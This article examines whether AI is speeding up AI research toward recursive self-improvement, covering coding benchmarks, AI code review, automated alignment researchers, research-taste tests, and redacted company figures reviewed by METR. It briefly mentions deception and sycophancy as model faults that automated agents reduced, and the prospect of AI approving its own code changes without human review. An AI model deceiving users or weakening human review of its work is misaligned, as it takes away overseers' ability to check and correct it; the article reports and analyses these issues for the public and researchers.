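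Scores on hard coding problems have the opposite fault of rising too early. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey that ran until 20 December 2025, asked about one such benchmark as an indicator of self-improving AI. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

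*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, describes a different measure that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, prefers. She would count the proposed code changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. Suppose a change takes a person four hours to write and one hour to review. If AI does all the writing, the same staff can handle five times as many changes, but no more than that, because people still have to review each one. If AI also does the reviewing, human time no longer limits the number of changes.

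Anthropic has already reached this limit and says human review has become a bottleneck. An AI reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which is useful but not enough to replace human reviewers.

Google DeepMind has published a figure close to Cotra's measure. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and about 12% did not. The 12% figure fits the company's finding of no significant speed-up much better than the share of code written by AI does. A company in a hurry could raise Cotra's measure by letting AI approve changes that a person should have read, so she also wants to know how much authority over higher-level decisions companies are giving to AI.

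### Two tests of research skill

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten of the measurable faults they worked on in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

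An agent working on such a problem can try something, measure the fault and try again, but it has no comparable measure when choosing which problem to work on. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

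Anthropic's own experiments show a similar split. The company asked AI agents to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

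In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked models what to do next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI with mediocre judgement could still speed up research enormously, with a few people choosing its problems. Those people would become the bottleneck, as code reviewers already have.

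### Who sees the figures

The best evidence about this sign is inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with only public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.)

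A company's published reports can leave out important information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

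According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An account of exactly how AI speeds up research would indeed help rivals do the same, but the redactions also leave the public with METR's conclusion and little of the evidence for it.

Cotra has suggested that companies could publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, so that a strong model could not stay secret until its release. They could also run randomised trials when they introduce new tools to their own staff. She also suggests that an independent body could combine the companies' figures into one anonymous total, though she doubts this would hide much, since there are so few companies. Companies could instead report confidentially to a government agency, as banks report to a central bank, but she thinks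 a small agency would struggle to interpret the data or to persuade anyone else in time. She prefers publication because researchers are still working out which figures matter.

OpenAI has said that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants outside auditors and government agencies to enforce the companies' safety frameworks, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

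### Has the sign appeared?

The sign Good himself proposed has not appeared. He described a machine that would surpass people at everything, but people still set the direction of research at all three companies, and AI is poor at telling good proposals from bad ones.

A weaker sign, that AI is substantially speeding up AI research, has probably appeared at Anthropic. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for this sign is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research. The company told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the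 company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

The evidence is too close to the threshold to settle this. METR's central estimate is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7, which falls short of a rule requiring AI to double progress by itself. The estimate of 1.4 and Google DeepMind's steady index also suggest that one company's results may not hold for the whole field.

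It is also unclear whether a doubling means that an explosion is near. A doubling would be unsurprising if AI were about to take over research completely, in which case the speed-up would keep growing, from 2 to 3 to 5. It would also be unsurprising if AI had automated coding and then run into the limits of computing power and human judgement, in which case progress would settle at a faster but steady pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress is not enough to show whether the acceleration will compound.
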